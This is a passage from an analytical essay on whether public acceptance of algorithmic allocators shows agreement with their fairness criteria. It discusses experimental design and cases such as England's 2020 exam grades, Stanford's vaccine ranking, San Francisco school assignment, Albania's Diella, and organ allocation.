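The constant, 5.0, is the average rating for a human who uses the preferred criterion. The coefficient 0.6 is the machine's advantage under the preferred criterion, and −1.6 is the effect of the rival criterion when a human decides. The last coefficient, 0.8, is the interaction term, which applies only when a machine uses the rival criterion. It measures how much smaller the rival criterion's penalty is for a machine than for a human (1.6 − 0.8), or equally how much larger the machine's advantage is under the rival criterion than under the preferred one (1.4 − 0.6).

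Readers often mistake 0.6 for the machine's average effect, which is 1.0. Researchers can obtain the averages directly by coding each variable as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1. The equation then becomes

*rating = 4.7 + 1.0 M − 1.2 R + 0.8 (M × R) + error,*

where 4.7 is the average of the four ratings.

Researchers need to code the criterion as "preferred" or "rival" for each parent, rather than as "hours" or "income". If half the parents favor each rule and everyone marks down the other by 1.2 points, hours and income will get the same average rating. The researchers would then conclude that parents don't care about the criterion, when they all do. Asking parents which rule they prefer before they read the decision also prevents them from adjusting their answer to suit it.

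The rating scale can create an interaction that isn't really there. A parent who would give the human 7, the top of the scale, cannot give the machine more, so the machine's measured advantage can shrink under the preferred criterion. Interactions are also harder to estimate than average effects. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and 100 parents read each description, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 0.15 for each of the two average effects and 0.30 for the interaction. With 25 parents per description, the interaction's standard error is 0.60, and the study could easily miss a true interaction of 0.8.

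Two-career couples may prefer working hours as the criterion because it gets them a place, so a study must account for parents' own results separately. The effect of a favorable outcome could also outweigh all others, as it did in the experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues. Researchers can randomize whether the parent in the description gets a place, which doubles the number of versions to eight, or they can ask parents about a city where they do not live.

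### Varying impartiality itself

The machine's 1.0-point advantage in this example combines the effects of everything people associate with a program. Parents may think it more impartial, quicker and better at arithmetic than an official, but also colder and worse at understanding an unusual family. Doubts about competence and a perceived lack of emotion both came up in the experiments by Lee and by Choi and Chao. If greater impartiality raises ratings by 1.5 points and coldness lowers them by 0.5, the study will measure only the net difference of 1.0.

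To isolate impartiality, researchers can keep the allocator the same and vary its opportunity to play favorites. An official could see either the applicants' names or only file numbers. A program's list could be final, or councillors could be able to move names up. Both allocators should have the same stated error rate, and the same clerk should answer parents' questions in every version, so that competence and warmth differ as little as possible. If the program's advantage disappears when the official sees only file numbers, impartiality probably explains it, but if the advantage remains, something else about the program matters.

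Researchers should ask separately how impartial, competent and warm each allocator seems, since a change meant to affect one belief can affect others. An official who sees only file numbers cannot favor a friend, but also cannot notice that a father has just lost his job. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people an algorithmic process for approving loans and found signs of such side effects. Adding human oversight had no detectable effect on overall ratings of procedural fairness, but an exploratory analysis suggested that it made the process seem less consistent and more biased. Adding a right to contest the decision did raise those ratings. The researchers did not measure distributive fairness or ask which applicants should get loans, so they could not tell whether people who liked the process also agreed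 with its criterion.

Researchers can also study expected bias using only human allocators. *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* argues that people's reactions to authorities from another group depend on whether they expect bias, and reports experiments on accepting decisions and on intentions to protest. Comparing officials from one's own group with officials from another avoids some of the differences between people and machines, because the officials may be equally competent, but it introduces other differences, such as hostility between the groups.

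### Changing the rule, breaking it and paying to object

A city that already uses a program to rank by hours can keep the program but start ranking by income. This should upset parents who agreed with ranking by hours, but not those who only trusted the program. Parents who had wanted ranking by income should be happier, so total complaints might stay the same, and the city would have to follow each group separately. Part of the reaction could also be annoyance at any change, since people expect a procedure to be consistent over time. A study can avoid this problem by using a written scenario and giving different parents different rules from the start.

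The opposite test keeps the rule the same but tells some parents about favoritism. Researchers could tell a random half of parents that an official had moved a councillor's niece up the list, and that the city caught this and restored the correct order before sending any letters. The criterion and the final list are then the same for both groups, so any fall in acceptance comes from what parents have learned about the procedure. Asking parents what the city should do next also helps. Those who agree with the hours rule will probably want the city to guard the list better, while those who had only put up with the rule may say that the city should also reconsider it.

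Asking people to choose a rule for someone else to apply comes closer to measuring only their agreement with the criterion. Parents could choose the rule for a distant city, where their own children have nothing to gain, after being randomly told that either an official or a program will apply it. If they are thinking only about who deserves a place, their choice should not depend on who applies the rule. If more of them choose hours for the official than for the program, some are using the criterion to control whoever applies it. A father who believes in need may still choose hours for an official he doesn't trust, because hours are easier to check.

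Saying "I would appeal" costs nothing, so researchers can learn more by charging for it. Suppose participants divide real money and can pay 50 cents from a bonus to appeal. A person who cares about money and also about objecting should appeal when

*chance of success × gain + value of objecting > fee.*

If the appeal has a 10 percent chance of gaining $4, its expected payoff is 40 cents. Anyone who understands the odds and still pays 50 cents values objecting at 10 cents or more. To find out what people object to, researchers could offer two appeals, one that checks whether the allocator followed the rule and one that has a panel consider a different rule. They could also remove the hope of personal gain by letting an appeal change only a stranger's share. The fee has to be small and come out of money that everyone receives, because otherwise it will measure who can afford to complain.

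Repeating the same questions over time can show what acceptance depends on. In *Can the Supreme Court Generate Public Acceptance of Election Rulings?*, Bartels and Kramon (2025) ran four nationally representative survey experiments between October and December 2020. Each time, they randomly varied whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump lost a hypothetical Supreme Court ruling on the election, and asked whether the loser should accept it. After news networks declared Biden the winner, fewer than half of Democrats thought he should accept a ruling against him. Their acceptance recovered after the Court dismissed a real Republican-led challenge to the results.

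Surveys taken only before October and after the inauguration would have missed this drop. The experiment cannot show why it happened. Bartels and Kramon allow that Democrats may have objected to losing or may have feared that the Court would not be impartial. In the kindergarten city, researchers could also ask parents about the criterion in every round. If acceptance fell after a scandal while the share of parents who favor hours stayed level, researchers could rule out a change of mind about the criterion as the cause.

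### How close have studies of algorithms come?

Martin and Waldman's *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022) varied more of the relevant features than most studies. In nine online surveys, each with 384 to 538 respondents, people read 20 to 30 short descriptions of decisions about online advertising, music playlists, video removal, hiring or insurance claims. They rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to +100. Depending on the survey, the descriptions also varied in whether the result was good for the person concerned, what information had influenced it and what safeguards applied.

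One survey described decisions made by humans, and another described decisions made by a program, with the same variations in results and information. The published regressions therefore allow a rough comparison of the penalties under each type of decision-maker.

| Points lost on the slider | Human | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Bad result for the person | 12.9 | 15.2 |
| Decision based partly on the day of the week | 31.3 | 32.2 |
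| Decision based partly on race | 40.3 | 42.4 |

In the invented example, using a machine halved the penalty for a criterion that people disliked. Here the penalties are nearly identical. Martin and Waldman ran their surveys separately over four months, so the two sets of respondents may differ in other ways, but a difference as large as the one in the invented example would probably still have shown up.

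Safeguards helped little against these objections. Judging by a comparison between two surveys, offering an appeal raised the average rating of decisions with bad results from −4 to 18. But in the survey that varied both results and safeguards, average ratings across good and bad results were only 8 points higher with an appeal than with a simple notice that a computer had decided. Decisions based partly on race were rated −34 without the appeal and −32 with it, a difference that is not statistically significant.

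The descriptions don't quite support reading race and the day of the week as rival criteria. Respondents first read, for example, that a program hires people by their predicted success in the job, and then that "it turns out" race had played a part. They learned at the same time that the company had departed from its announced criterion, which is a failure of impartiality, and that it had used a factor most people find irrelevant or offensive. The word "legitimate" is also ambiguous, since someone might deny that a decision was legitimate because racial discrimination in hiring is illegal. Martin and Waldman also never asked which criterion respondents preferred. They sometimes describe a good outcome as one that respondents agree with, but their experiment varied only whether the outcome was good for the person in the story.

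Waldman and Martin's companion study, *Governing algorithmic decisions*, applies the same method to public policy. It varies the type of decision, the safeguards, the input data and the errors in outcomes. Changing the input data can change the fairness criterion, but it can also change how accurate people expect the decision to be.

More recent work has concentrated on who decides. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) examines how the arrangement of human and algorithmic decision-makers affects perceptions of fairness. In *Legit or Not?*, a master's thesis on Dutch local government, Sanchez Velez (2025) crossed human involvement with task complexity in an experiment with 164 people. Participants considered algorithmic decisions less legitimate when the task was complex and when there was no human oversight. However, each version had only about 41 participants,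 and a more complex task may also lead people to imagine a different criterion. The 2026 hiring experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt did not vary the criterion either.

The experiment nearest to the kindergarten city is Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024). Their 4,250 participants, chosen to match the German population by age, gender and education, judged government decisions about relocating refugees, admitting students and allocating daycare places. In the daycare case, a mother wants a bilingual place for her three-year-old within walking distance of home. Either a human or an automated system decided, and participants received one of five kinds of reasons:

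- no reason at all
- a statement that the decision followed "applicable regulations"
- the general rule
- the rule, with an account of what would have had to be different for another result
- the rule, with an account of how it led to this result

Participants rated human decisions as fairer overall. Reasons specific to the individual case raised the ratings of both human and automated decisions, but raised those of automated decisions more and in some cases nearly closed the gap. This is useful evidence about explanations but less informative about criteria, because participants learned from the fuller reasons both which rule applied and that it had been applied to this particular mother. Ratings could have risen because participants approved of the rule, because the decision no longer looked arbitrary, or because the authority had taken the trouble to explain itself.

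Henning and Langenbach showed the rule to some participants and withheld it from others, but they did not vary the rule itself. A follow-up could keep their comparison of human and automated decisions, give every participant an equally detailed explanation, and vary whether the places go to the parents with the longest working hours or those with the lowest incomes. If participants first said which rule they preferred, the regression could be run on their answers.

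## What happens when the criterion of a working system becomes known?

Experimenters can randomly assign people different rules, but a real allocator applies the same rule to everyone. When its criterion becomes known, people usually learn at about the same time what they got and how carefully the allocator worked. If they protest, it may be because they reject the criterion, lost out, or have come to doubt the procedure.

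These explanations predict different things. People who reject a criterion should object to it even if they gained by it. If people object only because they lost, the winners should not object. People who doubt only the procedure should be satisfied with an audit or a better appeal that leaves the criterion unchanged. Real events seldom test all these predictions, and the best-documented ones are mostly failures, because a criterion that nobody minds rarely leads to an inquiry.

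### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government closed England's schools because of the coronavirus and cancelled that summer's exams, including the A-levels that decide university places. Schools instead submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, then adjusted the grades with an algorithm. The other three countries of the United Kingdom did something similar. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a later review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, describes all four models as mixtures of teachers' grades, rankings and past results, including those of earlier students at the same school.

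In a simplified example, suppose a tenth of a school's history students usually get an A, and this year the teachers expect six A's in a class of 30. The algorithm gives A's only to the three students ranked highest, so the fourth gets a B, however good she is.

Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, defended the rule to members of parliament that September. He argued that it reduced the differences between generous and strict schools, protected the following year's candidates from inflated grades, and left disadvantaged students better off than unadjusted grades would have (House of Commons Education Committee, transcript of *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020).

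Ofqual had made the outline of the rule public in April, when it consulted on its plans, including the use of statistics to correct grades that were too generous or too harsh. Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020) reports that 82 percent of those who answered the first question supported collecting schools' grades and rankings. Among students in Year 11 or above, who included most of those awaiting grades, 64 percent were in favour and 24 percent were opposed. The respondents had chosen to take part, so they may not have been typical. They could also approve of collecting rankings without approving of how the algorithm would use them. One parent had already noted that a ranking cannot show that a child is far ahead of the rest of the class.

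The Education Committee asked Ofqual in July to publish the full model immediately. According to Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, Ofqual published the details only on August 13, the day of the A-level results. About 40 percent of the results were lower than the schools had proposed, according to HuffPost UK's *Gavin Williamson Overruled Advice Not To Cancel Exams, Says Ofqual Chair*. Students protested in the streets, and within days the government let them have the grade their school had proposed if it was higher.

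Losing out clearly mattered, since the protests in England began when the grades arrived, although the outline had been public for four months. Participants in the Spliddit experiment had likewise reacted more to a table of who got what than to an explanation of the algorithm. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that where regulators had tested public opinion beforehand, they had mostly asked about how grades would be calculated, not about the impact on individuals.

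But ordinary exams disappoint people too. Taylor asked the committee to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80 percent chance of an A. In a normal year, 200 of them would do worse on the day and get a B. The algorithm was also designed to give 200 of them a B, using statistics and the teachers' rankings, although all 1,000 could reasonably consider themselves A students. The same number of students get a B either way, so disappointment alone cannot explain why only the algorithm caused an outcry.

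Students who lose out get a different reason in each case. After an exam, a student's B depends on what she wrote. In 2020 it depended on her teachers' ranking and on the results of earlier students at her school. She rejects the criterion if she thinks a grade should reward only her own work, and she objects to the procedure if she would have accepted an estimate as long as someone had looked at her case.

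Many critics thought the algorithm favored the rich. It gave more weight to teachers' grades in classes of fewer than 15, and Taylor acknowledged that this helped private schools. Halfon also cited government figures for grades C and above, in which the difference between schools' proposed grades and final grades was 10.42 percent for students from lower socioeconomic groups and 8.34 percent for those from higher ones. Ofqual replied that the differences between groups in final grades were similar to those in previous years. Both claims can be right, because the government compared final grades with the schools' proposals and Ofqual compared them with earlier results.

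The Office for Statistics Regulation accepts that the gaps did not widen, but thinks the belief that poorer students had suffered was a key cause of the discontent. It based this view on documents and meetings with the regulators, not on a survey of students. Better publicity for the figures might have reassured people who thought the algorithm was biased, but it would not have reassured anyone who knew that the gaps were no wider than before and objected to reproducing them.

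The procedure also had faults. Besides the late publication, the review lists limited challenge from outside statisticians and few human checks of individual results before release. Ofqual knew that the model could underrate strong students at weak schools, and expected to correct these cases through appeals. Yet in April it had proposed to allow appeals only over mistakes in the data or in calculating or issuing grades, which would not have helped a student who was underrated by a correct calculation.

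The government's change of course replaced the algorithm with teachers, a school's history with a judgment of each student, and many low grades with higher ones, all at once, so we can't tell from it which objection mattered most. When the education secretary promised in January 2021 to trust "in teachers rather than algorithms", he treated the use of an algorithm as the problem. Taylor came close to the same view when he said in a written statement that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, according to Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair*.

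The four countries' experience gives Taylor some support, since their models differed and none kept public confidence. But all four used schools' past grades for at least some qualifications, so the comparison doesn't show whether the public rejects any algorithm or only this criterion. Taylor also had a reason to prefer an explanation other than his organization's design.

### Grading in ordinary years

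Ordinary exam grading comes closest to a case in which people still accept a system once they know its criterion. Examiners mark each student's work, but they also use statistical evidence and expert judgment to set the grade boundaries, the marks that students need for each grade. The Office for Statistics Regulation observes that people may not understand this well, but that the system has public confidence because it is long established. When officials presented the 2020 method, some people may have assumed that it brought machines into a process that had not used statistics before.

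So a partly statistical criterion can be in use for years without an outcry. This is weak evidence that people keep accepting a system once they know its criterion, because many who accept it may not know how it sets the boundaries. Koriyama's published daycare points are no better evidence, since the study of them did not measure parents' opinions. Convincing evidence would be a survey showing that people who had lost under a rule and could describe it correctly still accepted the decision.

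### Stanford's first vaccines

Residents at Stanford's hospital, who are qualified doctors still in training, protested on December 18, 2020, the day the hospital had planned to celebrate its first Covid vaccinations. The first round had 5,000 doses. According to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020), the hospital had offered the vaccine to only seven residents, though it had about 1,300 residents and fellows.

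Stanford had ranked its staff with an algorithm. PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* explains that it followed instructions people had written and did not use machine learning. A critic quoted in Government Technology called the results "ludicrous" because a 68-year-old radiologist who worked from home could rank ahead of 29-year-old residents who worked in the emergency department every day.

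That result could occur without any error in arithmetic. The state's guidance for the same phase, the California Department of Public Health's *Allocation Guidelines COVID-19 Vaccine Phase 1A* (2020), had two initial goals: to keep essential health services running and to prevent severe illness in those at highest risk. A 29-year-old working in the emergency department has a strong claim under the first goal, and a 68-year-old has one under the second even if he works at home. The ranking depends on how much weight each goal gets.

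Stanford apologized for errors "in the execution" of a plan it had intended to be ethical and equitable, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). But if the program followed its instructions, the fault was in the instructions, which contained the criterion. As with the kindergarten city's consultant and nurse, a sort can follow a rule correctly and still fail to serve the rule's purpose.

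Residents seem to have shared the purpose. In a letter that Michigan Public (2020) quotes, their representatives complained that senior faculty with no in-person patients had received places while residents had worked in masks for ten months. They were objecting to the algorithm's criterion, but probably not to the one Stanford's leaders would have given if asked who should come first.

The residents' letter also criticized the procedure, saying that the leaders had found the error on Tuesday but decided not to correct it before announcing the allocation that Thursday. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that the residents wanted to know how the algorithm worked and when they would get their vaccinations. If they were right about the delay, an impartial program would have done little to reassure them, because people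 had knowingly let its result stand.

Almost everyone known to have protested had lost out. Staff who worked at home and had been offered a dose had nothing to gain from a different rule, so their opinions would be more informative, but nobody seems to have collected them. The residents' stated reasons were about exposure and secrecy, but they may have been angry because they lost out.

Unlike the English government, which handed the decision to somebody else, Stanford changed the criterion. Its new method gave more weight to exposure to Covid in clinical work, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020). The change suggests that Stanford's leaders came to see the criterion as the fault, whatever they had said about execution. It doesn't show what the residents thought, because the new method also gave more of them a vaccine, and residents who believed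 it was wrong to leave them unprotected might have found any procedure hard to accept.

### San Francisco's school choice

From 2011, San Francisco families ranked as many public schools as they wished, including any of 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm assigned the places. The district wanted children to have equal access to good schools and to learn in diverse classrooms. In 2018 its board voted to redesign the system, but late disclosure was not the problem. Robertson and Salehi investigated the reasons in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) by interviewing parents and analyzing the district's policy documents.

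The district appears to have used a method called top trading cycles. Children have priority at certain schools, for example because an older sibling goes there, and a lottery breaks ties. Suppose Ana has the highest priority at the school Ben likes best, and Ben has the highest priority at the school Ana likes best. The program lets them trade priorities, so each gets their first choice. It then removes them and looks for further trades among the remaining children. A trade can involve two or more children. A child who already has the highest priority at their favorite school gets a place there without trading.

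Economists value this method for two properties. A family cannot do better by lying about its preferences, and once the program finishes, no child can get a school they like more without another child getting one they like less. Neither property guarantees diverse classrooms. Suppose two schools have 50 places each, and 50 rich families prefer the first while 50 poor families prefer the second. The program gives every child their first choice, and the schools are completely segregated by wealth.

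Robertson and Salehi report that San Francisco had much the same problem. Even if every child had received their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated by race and income, with disadvantaged students concentrated in poorly served schools. The district already gave priority to children from neighborhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and most of them got their first choice. Many still enrolled in under-served schools, partly because a family without a car cannot easily get a child to a good school across the city if no school bus goes there.

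This case is better evidence about the criterion than the others. The objection would remain even if everybody got their first choice, so it cannot be due to losing out, cheating or a faulty program. The district compared the results with its own aims and found that satisfying preferences did not achieve them. Because the district was also the allocator, the case shows an institution giving up its own criterion rather than the public withdrawing its acceptance.

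Robertson and Salehi describe widespread dissatisfaction among families, whose reasons were more mixed. Some advantaged parents resisted wider access because they were intent on a few oversubscribed schools, which looks like fear of losing out. Others found it exhausting to research dozens of schools, which is a complaint about the procedure and not an accusation of favoritism. The interviews cannot show which objection was most common, because Robertson and Salehi did not count how many families held each view and their paper argues against relying on individual preferences.

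The district's African American Parent Advisory Council objected, for a different reason, that children had to leave their communities to find a good school. It asked the district to create strong programs in neighborhoods with few resources and protect local children's access to them. Parents could not ask for that by ranking schools. They could participate fully, receive their first choice, and still think the district was distributing the wrong thing.

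The district's policymakers had already rejected one proposal after learning its likely effects. In 2014 the doctoral student Matt Kasman showed them simulations of a plan to put local children ahead of those from underserved neighborhoods, and the simulations predicted less equal access. Both priority orders would have been equally impartial and easy to publish, so reading the rules would not have revealed this difference in access.

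### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government asked people to trust an allocator without publishing a criterion they could judge. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet member that would oversee all public procurement. Rama described it as immune to bribes, intimidation and favoritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). In a recorded message to parliament, Diella's avatar said it had no personal ambitions or interests.

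All these qualities concern impartiality. They do not determine how the state should weigh a low price against good work, or whether small local firms should have an advantage.

Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, and still mainly is one. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found no public evidence in February 2026 that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Its role in tenders was still unclear that September, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told the network that the project was still in development and that officials had barely finished writing its technical specifications.

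Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders for a criminal group. They have charged its director and deputy director. According to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, nobody accused had been indicted at the time of the report, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. There is no sign that anyone used Diella to commit the alleged offenses. The investigation matters to Diella's credibility because, although Diella has no interests of its own, whoever controls its data and instructions could influence its allocations.

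Two of the three explanations for public doubt hardly apply here. People cannot have rejected a criterion they have never seen, and without evidence that Diella has awarded a contract, there are no known losers. That leaves doubt about the procedure, which some Albanians expressed at once. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* cites social media users who predicted in September 2025 that even Diella would be corrupt in Albania. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for Diella's decisions. A few comments and a complaint by political rivals cannot show how most Albanians see the project, but they show that calling a machine incorruptible does not convince everyone.

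The government's latest plans keep more room for human checks. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that in November 2026 Rama presented a centralized procurement system in which AI would analyze risks and prepare documents, while Diella managed a virtual file on each business. A second AI system, Gjoni, is to join Diella and focus on particular procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes Rama's promise that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, and his hope that people will come to believe in "rightful winners and deserving losers". A losing bidder who knew the scoring rule could use such a check to find out whether it was applied to every bid. The bidder would still have to agree with the rule to think the loss was deserved.

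## What may a designer conclude from people's acceptance?

Imagine that the kindergarten city's program has run for five years and few families complain. A company is designing an AI system to allocate places in other cities and wants to copy the rule. Its designer might reason like this:

1. Parents accept the program's decisions.
2. People who accept an allocator's decisions consider its criterion fair.
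3. So parents consider it fair to rank families by working hours (from 1 and 2).
4. An AI system should apply the criterion that the people it affects consider fair.
5. So the AI system should rank families by working hours (from 3 and 4).

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject premise 1, 2 or 4. A lack of complaints is weak support for premise 1, because some parents are merely resigned. Premise 4 is doubtful because people can be wrong about fairness. For example, Das recounts that a Seattle committee that allocated scarce dialysis treatment in the 1960s relied heavily on candidates' supposed worth to society, which it judged largely by their economic status.

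Even if premises 1 and 4 are true, the argument fails at premise 2 when acceptance is procedural. The family that would have put the poorest first thinks the program's criterion is wrong, but accepts its decisions because nobody jumped the queue.

The designer could retreat to the claim that acceptance at least makes agreement more likely. How much more likely depends on the people who disagree. Say that 30 percent of parents agree with ranking by hours, and 90 percent of those parents accept the decisions. If 60 percent of the parents who disagree also accept them, because they trust the procedure, the share of accepting parents who agree with the rule is

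*(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39.*

Learning that a parent accepts the decisions therefore raises the chance that she agrees with the rule only from 30 to 39 percent. If parents distrusted the city so much that only 10 percent of those who disagree with the rule accepted its decisions, the chance would rise to 79 percent. Acceptance is poor evidence that people agree with the criterion when they trust the procedure, and a city uses a program partly in the hope of gaining that trust.

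### If people will never agree

The best defense of the designer does not rely on premise 2. Parents may never agree on a fairness criterion. If they don't, a procedure they can all accept is the most a city can get, and their acceptance is enough to justify using the rule.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses the term "the circumstances of politics" for situations like this one, in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. The city has to fill its places before the school year starts, even if parents still disagree. Jon Elster's *Local Justice* (1992), a study of how institutions allocate scarce goods and burdens, gives some reason to expect the disagreement to last. Besides need, best outcome and greatest gain, Das lists other principles Elster found in use, including waiting time, lotteries, quotas, and age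 and gender, as when women and children go first into the lifeboats. A community that has used many of these principles for generations is unlikely to settle on one at a designer's request.

Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, concludes that in health care it is easier to establish a fair process for setting priorities than to agree on principles. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* sets out the four conditions of the framework that Daniels developed with James Sabin. Decision-makers must make their decisions public, give relevant reasons for them and let people challenge them, and some mechanism must enforce these three conditions. *Setting priorities in health care organizations* applies the same reasoning to Canadian hospitals and regional health authorities, which often cannot find shared principles.

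Legal philosophers have an account of how a decision can bind someone who thinks it is mistaken. A reason to obey a rule is content-independent if it comes from an authority having made the rule, not from the merits of what the rule requires. Gur (2011), in *Are Legal Rules Content-Independent Reasons?*, cites two standard discussions of the idea, H. L. A. Hart's *Essays on Bentham* and Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom*. Whether such reasons exist is disputed, but Flanigan, in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, argues that people have reasons to obey the law because it is the law, and that these reasons sometimes amount to an obligation. A father who wanted income to decide could have such a reason to abide by the list, because the council had the authority to choose a rule and no list would work if every family ignored the rules it disliked.

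This defense can justify the city in using a rule that most parents would not have chosen. It gives the designer less support for using the rule elsewhere, because parents accepted the rule together with checks on everyone's hours, a right of appeal and a council they can vote out. A company that copies the rule without those safeguards, which parents trust, is copying only the part of the system that most parents reject.

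A fair process also cannot make every criterion acceptable. Daniels and Sabin require decisions to rest on relevant reasons, and it is hard to think of one for ranking families by surname. *Ethical priority setting for universal health coverage* holds that process and criteria both matter, and that a process should not replace contested criteria. It describes a growing consensus on three criteria for health care: cost-effectiveness, priority to the worse-off and protection against financial risk. If that is right, people may disagree less about which criteria should count than about how much weight each should have, and a designer can ask them about the weights.

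### A reason to comply is not evidence for the rule

A content-independent reason to comply with a rule is not evidence that the rule is right. If the council had chosen income instead of hours, parents would have had the same reason to comply, so that reason does not favor hours over income. In the calculation above, if parents who disagree with the rule accept decisions as often as those who agree, the chance that a parent agrees stays at 30 percent after we learn that she accepts.

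A trusted procedure can protect a bad criterion, because people who look for favoritism and find none may look no further. Hospitals in the United States used an equation with an adjustment for race to estimate kidney function, which helps determine when a transplant patient's waiting time begins. The adjustment put many Black patients at a disadvantage. An audit that looked only for favors or arithmetical errors would have found nothing wrong, because a hospital could apply the adjustment to every Black patient in the same way and a computer could then rank everyone by waiting time without error.

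A 2023 policy required transplant programs to correct candidates' waiting times. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. The policy was associated with an immediate rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among other candidates.

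Patients have since brought a proposed class action against the United Network for Organ Sharing, the nonprofit that ran the national system. The network replies that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the scores (Riley, 2026, *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*). Whatever its legal merits, the reply illustrates how part of a criterion can be built into a measurement that the written allocation rule does not mention. Neither report shows that trust in the system delayed the correction.

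People can also accept each of several rules and still be harmed by their combined effect. Following Elster, Das notes that a series of decisions may each seem just locally but together cause a larger problem for a particular group. A single mother could lose a kindergarten place because she works too few hours, and then a subsidized apartment because she joined the waiting list late. She might have no complaint about how either office treated her, and neither office would be responsible for the combined result.

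The danger is greater when the allocator profits from the criterion. For example, an employer could cite the Minecraft workers' fairness ratings to defend paying people less under an AI manager.

### Training a new allocator on approval ratings

Developers can build Premise 2 into a system without anyone stating it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and developers train the system to produce outputs that would earn high ratings. *The Right to AI* (2025) counts this among the methods that give the public influence over how AI models behave. But if the company trained its allocator on parents' ratings of existing systems, those ratings would partly reflect trust in the procedure, and the company would be training the allocator as if that trust were agreement with the rule.

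The invented ratings from the experiment with two allocators and two rules illustrate this. Parents rated an official 5.0 for using the rule they preferred and 3.4 for using the other, and they rated a program 5.6 and 4.8. If 70 percent of parents prefer the income rule and 30 percent prefer the hours rule, the average ratings are as follows.

| What parents rate | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Officials ranking by income | 0.7 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 3.4 = 4.52 |
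| Program ranking by hours | 0.3 × 5.6 + 0.7 × 4.8 = 5.04 |
| Program ranking by income | 0.7 × 5.6 + 0.3 × 4.8 = 5.36 |

Suppose the company has data from one city where officials rank by income and another where a program ranks by hours. A model that predicts ratings from the rule alone will predict that parents rate hours 0.52 points higher than income. If the same program had used both rules, parents would have rated income 0.32 points higher than hours.

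The model cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the allocator, because in these data only officials used income and only the program used hours. Adding the allocator as an input would not solve this, and neither would collecting more ratings of the same two systems. Once the new system ranks by hours everywhere, parents will have no other rule to rate, so later training will repeat the mistake.

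The company could avoid this by having parents rate a program that ranks by income, even if they only read a description of it. It could also ask them which rule they prefer and train on those answers. Otherwise, training may improve the ratings without changing the rule. For example, a system that also writes the refusal letters may learn to write kinder ones.

### Does long use turn acceptance into agreement?

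Parents who at first only tolerate the hours rule might come to believe in it, especially after years of arranging their work around it. They might also come to reject it as they see who keeps losing. One participant who divided snacks with Spliddit turned against the algorithm's rule after a single example.

To learn whether years of using a system change which fairness criterion people prefer, researchers would have to ask the same people before the system starts and again years later. The repeated surveys about Elián González and the 2020 election covered only months, and each concerned a single dispute. No long-term study of this kind seems to exist for an algorithmic allocator.

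The closest evidence is a set of opinions collected at one time about a system that was then 15 years old. Since 2005, the United States had ranked patients waiting for a lung partly by a score that gave two-thirds of the weight to urgency (how a patient was likely to fare over the next year without a transplant) and one-third to expected survival in the first year after one. In 2020 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national allocation policy, invited patients, professionals and the public to say how they would weigh these and other factors.

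In *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, Alcorn (2020) reports that every group gave survival more weight than the existing score did. The general public nearly reversed the score's balance, giving urgency 36 percent and survival 64 percent. Professionals at transplant hospitals stayed closest to the score, giving urgency 56 percent and survival 44 percent.

These participants still did not agree with the score's balance after 15 years of its use. They may have disagreed with it more in 2005, but nobody asked them then. The professionals' answers could mean that people come to agree with a score as they get used to it, but professionals also know more about the patients and may have had good medical reasons for their view.

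In the same project, the OPTN tried to infer values from practice. It hired a research firm to estimate, from records of past allocations, how much weight the existing policy gave each factor. Alcorn describes such records as a way to estimate the community's priorities, which comes close to premise 2. The firm estimated that the policy gave 81 percent of the weight to how near the patient was to the donor hospital. When participants stated their own priorities, they gave about 10 percent to efficient placement, the factor that covers distance, and ranked it last.

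The 81 percent figure exaggerates the contrast because it compares a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. At less extreme distances, nearness mattered far less but still outweighed every other factor. The records were good evidence of what the policy did, but not of what these people wanted it to do.

### Public input into organ allocation

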